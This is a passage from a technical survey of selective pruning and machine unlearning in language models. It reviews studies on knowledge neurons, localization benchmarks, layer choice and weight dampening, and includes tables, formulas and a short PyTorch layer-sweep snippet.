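Dai and colleagues then ran an experiment much closer to selective pruning. They chose four relations that often involve sensitive personal information. For each relation, they found the knowledge neurons of all its facts, selected the 20 that appeared most often (about 0.05% of the model's neurons), and set those neurons' output weights to zero. They then measured perplexity on prompts for the erased relation and for the other relations.

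| Erased relation | Perplexity on it, before → after | Change | Perplexity on other relations, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450.0 → 2,996.0 | +106.6% | 120.3 → 121.6 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +36.7% | 143.6 → 149.5 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279.0 → 5,202.0 | +128.2% | 120.1 → 125.3 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 | +141.2% | 138.0 → 151.9 | +10.1% |

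The edits are clearly selective, which is impressive for 20 neurons, but "erased" is too strong a word for the outcome. After the edit, BERT still predicted citizenship better than it had predicted work location before any edit. BERT could hardly predict people's places of birth even before the edit, with a perplexity of 1,450, so there was little to remove. The test of selectivity covers only other facts in cloze form, so it would not detect worse predictions on ordinary text.

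Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by changing the output weights of about four neurons to promote a new answer. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, while the same change to random neurons never succeeded. They present both experiments as proofs of concept, and note that they tested only single-word answers to fill-in-the-blank prompts and that models can express knowledge in less direct ways.

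### The dispute over "knowledge"

The knowledge neuron thesis is the claim that feed-forward neurons store facts and that changing them can control what a model outputs. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that the thesis is at best an oversimplification.

They ran the same search on grammar, using 283 pairs of a determiner and a noun, such as "those horses", each placed in 1,000 sentences. The search picked one BERT neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". It picked a second neuron for all the pairs with "these" or "those". Zeroing this plural neuron also made "several", "various" and "multiple" less likely, although the search had not used these words. So the method finds neurons for a grammatical rule as readily as for a fact such as the capital of Ireland.

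The plural neuron didn't follow the rule exactly either. Zeroing it also made "scattered" less likely. That word appears more often with plurals, but it can also modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words tend to occur together, rather than knowledge of grammar or facts.

Their more practical objection is that the edits seldom change the model's answer. In the four grammar tests for which they report accuracy before and after editing, BERT initially chose the grammatical word 97% to 100% of the time, and editing the neurons lowered its accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points. They also cite 2023 tests by Yao and colleagues, in which editing a fact's knowledge neurons to replace the fact succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

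They also tested ROME, a different method that changes one fact by rewriting a feed-forward weight matrix. ROME succeeded at least 96% of the time on the exact wording targeted, but often failed on equivalent wordings. When they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". When they edited it to give Rome as Canada's capital, it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada. These results don't directly test knowledge neurons or deletion, but anyone who deletes a fact should check whether the model still produces it when the prompt is reworded.

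For pruning, it matters less whether the stored patterns count as knowledge, because deleting word associations would be enough if the model then stopped giving the answer. The finding that answers rarely change is more serious, but it mainly counts against the idea that a fact depends on two to five neurons. Dai and colleagues had already acknowledged that a widely spread fact would need more neurons, and selective pruning removes far more than five.

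Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did change answers in newer models that predict the next token, as reported in *Truth Neurons*. They gave six models a true and a false answer to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked them to pick the true one. They then subtracted each neuron's attribution for the false answer from its attribution for the true one. A neuron that only helps the model choose an option scores about the same on both, so the subtraction filters it out, much as a retain set does for activation scores.

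Zeroing 37 units reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 62.2% to 43.3%, while zeroing 37 random ones left it at 62.1%. Zeroing 35 units in Qwen2.5-3B reduced its accuracy from 65.7% to 58.6%. OLMo-2-7B dropped only 1.4 points after 655 units were zeroed, but its starting accuracy of 50.8% was already close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

These results aren't quite comparable with Dai's, because Li and colleagues searched the attention and feed-forward parts and set the threshold by hand for each model. They also concern choosing between answers in general, not forgetting one fact. Li and colleagues selected neurons on one half of the questions and ran their statistical tests on the other half, which is worth copying because a neuron chosen for its effect on some examples will tend to look effective on those same examples.

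### Testing the search on planted memories

Even if zeroing some neurons hurts an answer, the search may not have found the right ones. To test this, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted the information themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a random 1% or 0.1% of a model's neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model could recite the sentence. They then checked how many of the chosen neurons each search method could find.

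They compared integrated gradients with four other methods. One ranks neurons by activation, and another, Zero-Out, tries deleting each neuron in turn. The remaining two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from work on shrinking networks. They give every neuron a mask value $m$, freeze the model's weights, and train the mask values to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{mem}}(x)+\lambda\sum_l R(m^l),$$

where $\ell_{\text{mem}}(x)$ is the model's loss on the target sentence $x$, the sum runs over the layers, and $R$ is a penalty that pushes mask values towards zero. The neurons with the highest values at the end are the ones the model most needs to recite the sentence.

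All five methods did much better than chance. The two learned masks did best, followed by integrated gradients and Zero-Out, and then activation. When the planted neurons made up 0.1% of the model and Hard Concrete could select 0.5%, it found over 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models.

In a second test, Chang and colleagues used text that the models had memorized in ordinary training, such as addresses, famous quotations and passages of the Bible. They switched off the top 0.5% of neurons in every layer except the lowest, then measured how many percentage points accuracy fell on the target text and on other memorized texts.

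| Search method | GPT-2 XL: target | GPT-2 XL: other texts | Pythia-6.9B: target | Pythia-6.9B: other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Activation does far better here than in BERT, but the tasks differ, and so does the number of neurons. Half a percent of each layer adds up to about 1,500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, compared with about four in Dai's test. Activation still causes less forgetting than integrated gradients and does more harm. Each method received only the target text, so activation again had no retain set, and these figures probably understate what a differential score could do.

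Integrated gradients appears to do the least damage to other texts, but partly because it erases less of the target. Switching off only 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete gives a fairer comparison, since this erases about as much of the target as switching off 0.5% with integrated gradients. In Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete at this setting caused a drop of 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other texts, compared with 32.3 and 4.9 for integrated gradients. Hard Concrete was also slightly more selective in GPT-2 XL. But integrated gradients was clearly better in Pythia-2.8B, where it caused a drop of 2.1 points on other texts, compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

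Zero-Out directly measures the effect of deleting one neuron, which integrated gradients estimates, but it didn't come first on either measure. Chang and colleagues infer that the effects of single deletions don't reliably predict the effect of deleting many neurons at once. If two neurons each supply the same part of an answer, deleting either one may change nothing, so both get low scores. The learned masks avoid this problem because they are learned for all the neurons together.

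No method found neurons specific to one text. Switching off the neurons for one address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and the neurons for lines from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped. This could be a fault in the methods, but Chang and colleagues also suggest that models may use the same neurons for related texts. If so, deleting neurons couldn't remove one address without harming others, even with a perfect search method.

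### A newer test, and why it can't settle the matter

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, criticise Chang's benchmark for planting information by training the chosen neurons on one sentence alone, without mixing in general text. They planted the details of 1,200 invented people in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters while continuing the models' normal training. They split the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups were to be forgotten.

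They then tested whether existing unlearning methods changed the right weights. They measured the probability that a method altered a randomly chosen forget-group weight more than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, while a version given the weights to change in advance scored 0.915. The best existing method still suppressed the addresses nearly as well as that version, so a model can stop giving an answer even when the edit barely targets the weights responsible for it.

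The three methods did not include attribution to single neurons or selective pruning, and the measure would be unfair to both. Because the planted weights are scattered at random, about 15% of any neuron's eligible weights belong to the groups to be forgotten. A method that picks whole neurons would therefore score close to 0.5 whichever neurons it picked. Chang's benchmark, which plants sentences in whole neurons, is a better test for pruning, although its training is artificial.

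Boglioni and colleagues also explain why researchers plant information in a model. If the neurons chosen by attribution are treated as the true location of a fact, another method's score measures only its agreement with attribution, and both could be wrong. They cite Hase and colleagues (2023) and Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that targeting the parameters a search had identified did not explain whether editing or unlearning succeeded.

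### SIMU: choosing what to retrain

Researchers can also use attribution to choose which parts of a model to retrain. In *SIMU*, Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) compute integrated gradients over all the answers in a forget set and mark a unit as critical if its score is above a set fraction of the highest score in its layer. They then fine-tune the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set. This training can change the attention layers, but in the feed-forward layers it can change only the weights of critical units.

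SIMU's "neurons" are entries of the feed-forward layer's output, each of which combines contributions from every neuron in the layer. OLMo-1B has 2,048 of these entries per layer and 32,768 in total. SIMU's neuron counts are therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary neurons a forget set involves.

Dai and colleagues take gradients of the answer's probability, but Agarwal and colleagues take gradients of the loss, which falls as the probability rises. As printed, the loss-based formula therefore gives negative scores to units that support the answer and positive scores to units that hinder it. Unless Agarwal and colleagues' program reverses the sign somewhere, the mask selects the wrong units.

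The share of critical units varied enormously.

| Model | Benchmark | Critical units | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | TOFU | 722 | 0.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B | LUME | 1,870 | 1.4% |
| OLMo-1B | TOFU | 29,554 | 90% |
| OLMo-1B | LUME | 23,089 | 70% |

LUME combines invented stories, fake personal details and real documents from training data. The mask is selective in LLaMA, but in OLMo it excludes so little that SIMU is close to the ordinary fine-tuning it is meant to improve on.

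The gains are modest. On TOFU, restricting the updates in LLaMA raised exact-match accuracy on the retain set from 72.25% to 78.00%, but accuracy on the forget set, which should be low, also rose from 10.25% to 20%. In OLMo, forget-set accuracy fell from 22.75% to 10.25% and retain-set accuracy from 78.00% to 75.50%. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare their mask with a random one of the same size, so some of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights.

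They also counted how many critical units the forget and retain sets share in OLMo on LUME. They report 1,768 "forget-only" units, critical for the forget set alone, and 14,968 "dual" units, which they define as mattering for both. By these counts, about 89% of the units critical for the forget set were also critical for the retain set. They also report 2,802 units active in both the forget-only mask and the dual mask, which is impossible if the forget-only mask has only 1,768 units. Nor do the counts add up to the 23,089 critical units they list for the same model and benchmark. It seems safe to conclude only that the shared units greatly outnumber the unshared ones.

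Including the shared units gave slightly better results than leaving them out, though Agarwal and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. Including them makes sense for fine-tuning, which can adjust a shared unit while preserving its function on the retain set. Zeroing the unit would remove that function too, so pruning couldn't safely include shared units.

### Attribution or activation scores

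Attribution measures each neuron's effect on the probability of a particular word, so it needs a known answer. It works well for removing a fact such as a phone number or a place of birth, if one can write several prompts for it. It is harder to apply to a skill such as programming. One can treat the next token of a program as the answer, as SIMU does with the tokens of its answers, but attribution will then also give high scores to neurons that predict brackets and spaces, so a retain set would still be needed.

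The method also needs gradients, and by the usual estimate, calculating one takes about three times as much computation as making a prediction. Twenty steps therefore take about sixty times as much as the single prediction that an activation score needs. At 13.3 seconds per fact on BERT-base, which is tiny by current standards, all 27,738 of Dai's facts would take roughly 100 hours. SIMU uses only three to five steps, which takes less computation but makes the estimate coarser.

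Unlike activation scores, gradient attribution distinguishes a neuron that raises the probability of an answer from one that lowers it, even if both fire equally strongly. Activation scores need only sample text and take less computation, which makes them practical for a skill spread over 100,000 tokens of code, where missing a few important neurons or deleting a few irrelevant ones may not matter much. An engineer removing a single fact hopes to delete only a few neurons, so each wrong choice matters more and the extra computation for attribution is easier to justify.

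## Choosing layers and components to prune

Besides ranking neurons by score, the engineer has to choose between pruning feed-forward neurons and attention neurons, and decide how to spread the deletions over the layers.

### Neurons inside an attention head

An attention head takes a weighted average over tokens. If $x_j$ is token $j$'s vector and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives it, the head computes

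$$V_j = W_v x_j + b_v,\qquad Z_i=\sum_j A_{ij}V_j.$$

The entries of $V_j$ are *value neurons*, and the entries of $Z_i$ are *pre-out neurons*. The output weights $W_o$ then turn $Z_i$ back into a vector of the usual length. Pochinkov and Schoots use pre-out neurons in their main experiments.

To delete a pre-out neuron, they zero its row of $W_v$, its entry in $b_v$ and its column of $W_o$. For a feed-forward neuron, they zero the row of $W_{\text{in}}$, the bias and the column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Deleting a pre-out neuron also silences the matching value neuron, because the head averages each entry separately. The two kinds of attention neuron therefore differ only in where the engineer measures activations, before the averaging or after it. In a preliminary test on OPT-1.3B, the choice made almost no difference. (In models such as Mistral 7B, several heads share one set of value neurons.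 Zeroing a row of $W_v$ there would affect all of them, so it is safer to zero only the column of $W_o$.)

Pochinkov and Schoots do not prune the embeddings or the final weights that turn vectors into predictions, to avoid blacklisting particular words in every context.

### Feed-forward neurons usually separate better

To compare the two components, the researchers removed one kind of neuron in steps of 2% until none remained, and measured accuracy on code and on the Pile after each step. The table gives the largest gap between the two accuracy drops at any of the 50 steps.

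| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

They plot such runs as percentages of the starting accuracy, so the gaps are probably in that unit too. Taking the best of 50 steps overstates how well every method works, and the model may be too damaged to use at the step with the widest gap.

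Feed-forward pruning is far more selective than attention pruning in OPT and clearly more selective in Galactica and RoBERTa. The two are best treated as tied in Pythia, because the paper's text describes feed-forward pruning as marginally better but its own figures show attention pruning ahead by 0.4.

Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that the ranking may depend on the task. When they reversed the experiment, trying to make the model forget the Pile and retain code, some methods of pruning attention neurons did worse than deleting neurons at random. In OPT-1.3B, also deleting 0.5% of attention neurons with each 2% of feed-forward neurons made little difference. But to make GPT-2 Large less toxic, they pruned only attention neurons.

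They also tried deleting whole heads, on the theory that the neurons within a head have related meanings. They scored each head by the mean or median importance of its neurons. This comparison used 20 steps and a more lenient accuracy measure, which counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten and ignores the 50 most common tokens. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap was 65.6 for feed-forward neurons, 37.6 for attention neurons and 15.1 for heads. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 38.7, 37.4 and 18.9. Galactica's figures for feed-forward neurons and heads are identical to OPT's, which may be a copying error. Heads came last in every model, which is unsurprising because deleting a head removes dozens of neurons at once, including general ones as well as specialised ones.

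### Are attention neurons the right units?

A single attention neuron may not be a natural unit. No activation function comes between $W_v$ and $W_o$, so one can mix a head's neurons with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in $W_o$ without changing what the model computes. Little in training therefore pushes a skill to line up with any one of these neurons. In a feed-forward layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the same mixing would change what the model computes.

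Pochinkov and Schoots tried to find better units with singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into perpendicular directions and a strength for each:

$$W_oW_v = USV^\top,\qquad W_v'=\sqrt{S}\,V^\top,\qquad W_o'=U\sqrt{S}.$$

OPT's accuracy on code was 70.457% before the conversion and 70.456% after it, so the conversion worked as intended. But pruning the new neurons was no more selective than pruning the original ones, and possibly slightly less. This may be because the decomposition sorts directions by how strongly the head transmits them, regardless of which text uses them. Choosing directions by comparing code with prose might make pruning more selective.

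### The dropout hypothesis

Meta trained OPT and Galactica with dropout, which sets a random 10% of activations to zero at each training step. RoBERTa was also trained with dropout, but Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes feed-forward neurons more task-specific, and that applying it to attention neurons during training might make them more task-specific too.

The researchers had expected dropout to make a skill harder to cut out, because a model that can't rely on any one neuron should learn to keep backups. In support of their revised view, that dropout makes skills easier to cut out, they cite a 2023 experiment by Pona in which dropout suppressed superposition.

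The comparison is weak evidence because Pythia is the only family without dropout, so anything else peculiar to Pythia could explain the result. OPT uses ReLU instead of Pythia's GELU. Galactica has no bias terms and was trained mostly on scientific text, whereas Pythia was trained on the Pile, which is also the retain set. Galactica is probably the closest match, since it has the same activation function as Pythia and also predicts the next token. Its feed-forward result is only 6.2 points higher.

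Support for the dropout hypothesis depends on the measure. In the main comparison, Pythia also has the best attention result of the four models, and dropout in the feed-forward layers would not obviously explain why OPT's attention neurons separate so much worse. On the more lenient measure, Pythia's attention result is level with the others and only its feed-forward result is low, as the hypothesis predicts.

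Dropout is a plausible but untested explanation, so it is a poor basis for choosing which component to prune. A proper test would be to train two copies of a small model that differ only in dropout, then prune both. For any particular model, trying both kinds of pruning takes little computation and shows which works better.

### One ranking or a quota per layer

The engineer can rank all the neurons in the model together and delete the highest-scoring ones wherever they are, or use a quota to delete the same share of every layer. Pochinkov and Schoots describe each step as removing 2% of the feed-forward neurons, which could describe either method.

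A single ranking is the natural choice if scores are comparable between layers. They roughly are, because the ratio cancels differences of scale, apart from the effect of the constant $\epsilon$. For example, a neuron in an early layer might have a mean absolute activation of 0.10 on code and 0.01 on text, and one in a late layer 2.5 and 0.25. Both are ten times as active on code, but with $\epsilon = 0.01$ the early neuron scores 5.0 and the late one 9.6, only because the late neuron's activations are larger. Setting $\epsilon$ to a fixed fraction of each layer's average activation would fix this.

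A single ranking can also concentrate the deletions in one or two layers, which may do more damage than spreading the same number across the model. A per-layer quota prevents that, but it also forces deletions in layers that have no neurons worth deleting. If no neuron in a layer scores above 1.5, a 2% quota still removes the top 2%, even though those neurons are nearly as active on ordinary text as on code. One compromise is to use a single ranking but cap the share removed from any layer.

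### Where specialised neurons are

If specialised neurons clustered at a known depth, the engineer could search only there. Dai and colleagues found most of BERT's knowledge neurons in the top layers, but they searched only at the blank and so missed any neurons that respond to "Ireland" earlier in the sentence. Their result may reflect where BERT outputs facts more than where it stores them.

*Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) applied selective pruning to the feed-forward neurons of Mistral 7B, with each of 19 kinds of text in turn as the forget set and the Pile as the retain set. For each kind, it removed neurons until next-token accuracy on that text had fallen by 20%. This took an average of 3.4% of the neurons (± 2.6 points). In an image model, reaching the chosen drop took 12.5% (± 6.0 points).

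Pruning for one kind of text often damaged performance on related kinds but not on unrelated ones. Pruning for PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, reduced accuracy on MMLU's professional medicine questions to 65% of its starting value. Some effects were stronger in one direction than the other. Pruning for StackExchange, a set of question-and-answer forums, reduced accuracy on code to 76% of its starting value, about the same drop as on StackExchange itself, while pruning for code reduced accuracy on StackExchange only to 86%.

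Other effects are hard to explain. Pruning aimed at philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its starting value, while pruning aimed at the proceedings themselves cut it only to 78%. Pruning aimed at legal opinions did not change accuracy on the professional law questions, which suggests that the deleted neurons encoded the style of legal text more than knowledge of the law.

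Pochinkov and colleagues also measured how much the neurons selected for different kinds of text overlapped. Related kinds, such as PubMed abstracts and PubMed papers, overlapped at least as much in the trained model as in a copy with random weights, while most unrelated kinds overlapped less. The overlaps in the two models were still correlated, which they take as a sign that some structure exists before training. But shared vocabulary is a simpler explanation and probably accounts for part of the overlap, because two texts with many words in common will excite the same neurons in any network.

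In one experiment, researchers divided each layer of Mistral into 128 equal-sized clusters of neurons with similar input weights, then checked whether the neurons selected for a given kind of text were concentrated in a few clusters. These neurons were more concentrated in early and late layers than in middle ones. Because the researchers selected the same share of neurons in every layer, the comparison can't show which layers contain the most specialised neurons. At most, it suggests that similar input weights are a better guide to a neuron's speciality in early and late layers.

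The image model results are a reason to consider pruning more than the feed-forward layers. Pruning became much less selective as the target drop in accuracy rose from 50% towards 80%. The researchers suspect that the unpruned attention layers were still passing on too strong a signal.

### A layer that stores a fact may not be the best to edit

The place where a model stores something might not be the best place to intervene. The main evidence comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which located facts with a technique called causal tracing. The technique takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". In the paper's example, this cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Causal tracing then copies vectors from a normal run into the noisy one, at one position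 and a few neighbouring layers at a time. If a copy makes "Seattle" likely again, the copied vectors must have been carrying the fact.

They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They then used ROME, which rewrites a fact in one feed-forward matrix, to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. ROME generally worked no better at the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

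ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and all the others. The 94.7% is therefore a weaker argument for choosing layers carefully than it seems.

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is closer to unlearning. Across their five kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing results explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

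To explain this result, Hase and colleagues hypothesize that one layer can override another. Each layer adds its output to a running total for the token. If layer 18 adds something that points towards "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 can add something stronger that points towards another city. The model then gives the new answer even though the original fact may still be stored at layer 18. If so, the layer where tracing finds a fact need not be the layer where editing has the most effect. They tested only short factual prompts on two fairly small models.

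Pruning is a more limited edit than ROME, which writes something new into a layer, because zeroing a neuron only removes what that neuron was adding. Deleting neurons in a layer that contributes nothing to a fact can't remove the fact, so location should matter more for pruning than for ROME. Even so, the layer that stores the fact might not be the best one to prune. Its neurons may serve other purposes, and deleting the earlier neurons that recognise the subject and supply the storing layer with its input could then have fewer side effects. Another layer may also hold a copy of the fact.

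How an engineer locates knowledge may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the stage where feed-forward layers look up a fact, such as an athlete's sport, from the later stage where the model extracts it for the answer. The paper hypothesizes that the lookup stage is the better target. If the fact is still present in the vectors passing between layers, an attacker may find another way to extract it. Pruning only the top layers could leave the fact in those vectors.

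Boglioni and colleagues provide evidence that how long forgetting lasts depends on which weights are changed. They planted facts in chosen weights, then let an unlearning method change only those weights. This made email addresses harder to recover than existing methods did. The chosen weights were scattered at random across all but the last two layers, so the result supports precise targeting but does not favour any particular depth.

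### Different facts, different layers

Some methods use one layer for the whole forget set. RMU, for example, trains the model to scramble its internal vectors at a single layer chosen by trial and error. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer suits every input.

Researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, and another copy on everything except the 5% they wanted the model to forget. The second copy correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about the omitted authors, probably mostly ordinary words. When they replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the first copy's vector and ran the second copy's remaining layers, accuracy rose to 100%.

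A transplant into the last layer is almost certain to work because almost no computation remains, so the earliest layer at which a transplant works is more informative. That layer varied widely from token to token, which means the model had determined the answer many layers earlier for some tokens than for others.

TULIP estimates this point for each token by applying the model's final output weights to the vector at every layer and finding the earliest layer from which the answer remains the top prediction. It then trains the model so that the vector at that layer no longer points towards the answer.

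Kim and colleagues tested whether the choice of layer mattered by repeating the training with one fixed layer for the whole forget set, trying different depths. They measured *forget quality*, a p-value that is high when the edited model is hard to tell apart from one never trained on the forget set. Even the best fixed layer did worse than choosing a layer per input, as TULIP does. But this was a single run on one model and one forget set, and TULIP's score in that run (0.997) was higher than its average over three runs (0.89).

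They also added per-input layers to four existing methods, and forget quality rose for all of them. Three of the four normally act on the model's output, so their improvement doesn't show that per-input layers beat a fixed intermediate one. The fourth, RMU, normally acts on a fixed intermediate layer. Its forget quality rose from 0.088 to 0.394, while a measure of the model's general usefulness fell from 0.942 to 0.937. This result also comes from a single run.

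In the same results, a fixed-layer method called LUNAR beat TULIP on Llama-3.2-3B with 10% of the authors to forget, averaging 0.37 to TULIP's 0.16. The evidence therefore supports choosing layers per input for this sort of training on invented facts, but doesn't show that a fixed layer is always worse.

TULIP is only indirectly relevant to pruning, because it deletes nothing and its training changes every layer up to the chosen one. A pruned neuron is gone for every input, so selective pruning can't switch layers from one question to the next. TULIP is still relevant because a model settles on answers to different questions at different depths, so an engineer who prunes a single layer will probably miss part of the forget set.

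### Running a layer sweep

Since none of this work identifies the best layers in advance, it makes sense to measure them. A layer sweep prunes the same number of neurons in one layer at a time, restores the weights, and moves on to the next. In a gated model of the Llama type, zeroing a neuron's column of $W_{\text{down}}$ is enough to remove its contribution:

```python
results = []
for i, layer in enumerate(model.model.layers):
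    W = layer.mlp.down_proj.weight.data    # one column per neuron
    saved = W.clone()
    W[:, scores[i].topk(m).indices] = 0
    results.append((i, accuracy(forget_test), accuracy(retain_test)))
    W.copy_(saved)
```

Here `scores[i]` holds the scores for layer `i`, `m` is the number of neurons to delete, and `accuracy` measures next-token accuracy. The test texts should differ from those used for scoring.

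The drop on each dataset is the unpruned model's accuracy minus the pruned model's, and selectivity is the code drop minus the prose drop. Suppose deleting 5% of layer 4 lowers accuracy by 6.0 points on code and 4.0 on prose, while deleting 5% of layer 20 lowers it by 2.5 and 0.3. Layer 20 is slightly more selective, at 2.2 against 2.0, but more importantly, pruning it does far less damage to prose. Layers can be compared fairly by repeating the sweep with `m` at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the layer and measuring how far code accuracy has fallen when prose accuracy has dropped by, say, half a point.

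Two controls are worth the extra time. Deleting `m` random neurons from each layer shows how fragile the layer is to any deletion, and a layer is only worth considering if deleting its high-scoring neurons works better than deleting random ones. Repeating the sweep on a second sample of text shows how much of the pattern is noise. With 100,000 predictions per test, the sampling error on an accuracy figure is at least 0.16 points, so small differences between neighbouring layers mean little.

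Sweeping a 32-layer model at four pruning sizes, with two test sets of 100,000 predictions each, takes 25.6 million predictions. Adding one random control doubles that.

The sweep can mislead because it tests each layer with all the others intact, so two layers that duplicate each other's work may both look useless. The last step is therefore to prune several layers together and compare three versions of the model, each with the same total number of neurons deleted. The first version deletes them from the best layers in the sweep, the second by one ranking over the whole model, and the third by an equal quota per layer. The version to keep is the one that loses the most performance on the forget set for the same loss of performance on the retain set.

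## Zeroing, dampening and deciding when to stop

After ranking the neurons and choosing the layers, the engineer edits the weights. The simplest edit is to delete the chosen neurons. A gentler one, called dampening, only weakens them.

### Deleting a neuron in the weights

As in the layer sweep, zeroing a feed-forward neuron's output weights removes its effect. Zeroing its input weights and bias also works if the activation function has $\sigma(0)=0$, as ReLU, GELU and SiLU do. Pochinkov and Schoots zero both the input and output sides. In a gated layer, that would mean zeroing the neuron's rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ and its column of $W_{\text{down}}$.

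Zeroing a neuron's input weights as well as its output weights doesn't change the edited model's behavior, but it matters if someone later trains the model. The gradient for a neuron's output weights is proportional to its activation, and the gradient for its input weights depends on its output weights. If everything is zero, both gradients are zero, and fine-tuning the existing weights can't restore the neuron. If only the output column is zero, the neuron still fires on code, and training can rebuild the column. Zeroing only the output weights is therefore fine for a layer sweep but not for the finished edit. Even zeroing both sets of weights only stops the pruned neurons from recovering, since the remaining ones can still learn the skill.

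The engineer edits the weights once, and the model then runs the same program on matrices of the same size. It needs no extra time or memory, unlike with methods such as Neuron Adjust, which shift activations while the model runs. It isn't faster either, because the computer still multiplies by the zeros. Removing the zeroed rows and columns would reduce computation slightly, but the layers could then have different widths, which standard software may not accept.

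### Why zero, and not the average

Most neurons are usually at or near zero, so zeroing one has the same effect on later layers as the neuron being inactive. This is less true of attention neurons, because Pochinkov and Schoots found that the activations of many also have a heavy tail or a second peak. If a neuron is usually at 2.0 on ordinary text, zeroing it shifts the layer's output by $-2.0\,v_i$ on nearly every token, including tokens unrelated to the unwanted skill.

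The obvious remedy is to fix the neuron at its average activation on the retain set, $\bar a_i$, instead of at zero. This also costs nothing at run time, because the engineer can add the constant to the output bias:

$$b_{\text{out}}' = b_{\text{out}}+\sum_{i\in P}\bar a_i v_i,$$

where $P$ is the set of pruned neurons. In the example, ordinary text would on average see no change, while a code token on which the neuron used to reach 5.0 would lose $3.0\,v_i$.

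Pochinkov and Schoots tried this on attention neurons, and it did not work well in early tests. They report no figures and offer no explanation. There may have been little to correct, since a neuron with a high score usually has small activations on the retain set, and so a small average there. That would explain a lack of benefit, but not any harm. They also mention replacing the activation with one from a different text, but report no test of it. This would have to be done while the model runs, so it suits experiments better than a permanent edit.

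### Dampening single weights

Zeroing a fixed set treats a neuron that barely made the list exactly like the one at the top. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, worked out a graded alternative for image classifiers. Their method, SSD for short, edits single weights instead of neurons and measures importance with gradients. The importance of weight $\theta_i$ on a dataset $D$ is

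$$F_i(D)=\text{average over } D \text{ of }\left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. This is one entry of the Fisher information matrix, and it estimates how sensitive the predictions are to that weight.

Zeroing every weight with any importance for the forget set would wreck the model, because most weights matter at least slightly to most images. Zeroing only the weights whose forget importance is more than $\alpha$ times their retain importance is much safer, and closely resembles selective pruning. But Foster and colleagues object that this rule is all or nothing. To protect the retain set, the engineer has to raise $\alpha$, and then too few weights qualify for the model to forget. SSD therefore shrinks the selected weights by an amount that depends on how specialised they are:

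$$\theta_i'=\begin{cases}\min\!\left(\dfrac{\lambda F_i(D)}{F_i(D_{\text{forget}})},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } F_i(D_{\text{forget}})>\alpha F_i(D),\\[2ex] \theta_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $D$ is the whole training set, including the forget set. Foster and colleagues use it instead of the retain set because they can then calculate $F_i(D)$ once, store it and discard the training data. When the forget set is small, $F_i(D)$ is nearly the same as the importance calculated on the retain set.

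Suppose $\alpha=3$ and $\lambda=1$, and a weight has a forget importance of 8 and an overall importance of 2. Its forget importance exceeds the threshold of $3\times2=6$, so SSD selects the weight and multiplies it by $2/8=0.25$. With a forget importance of 100, the factor would be 0.02. With a forget importance of 5, SSD would leave the weight unchanged.

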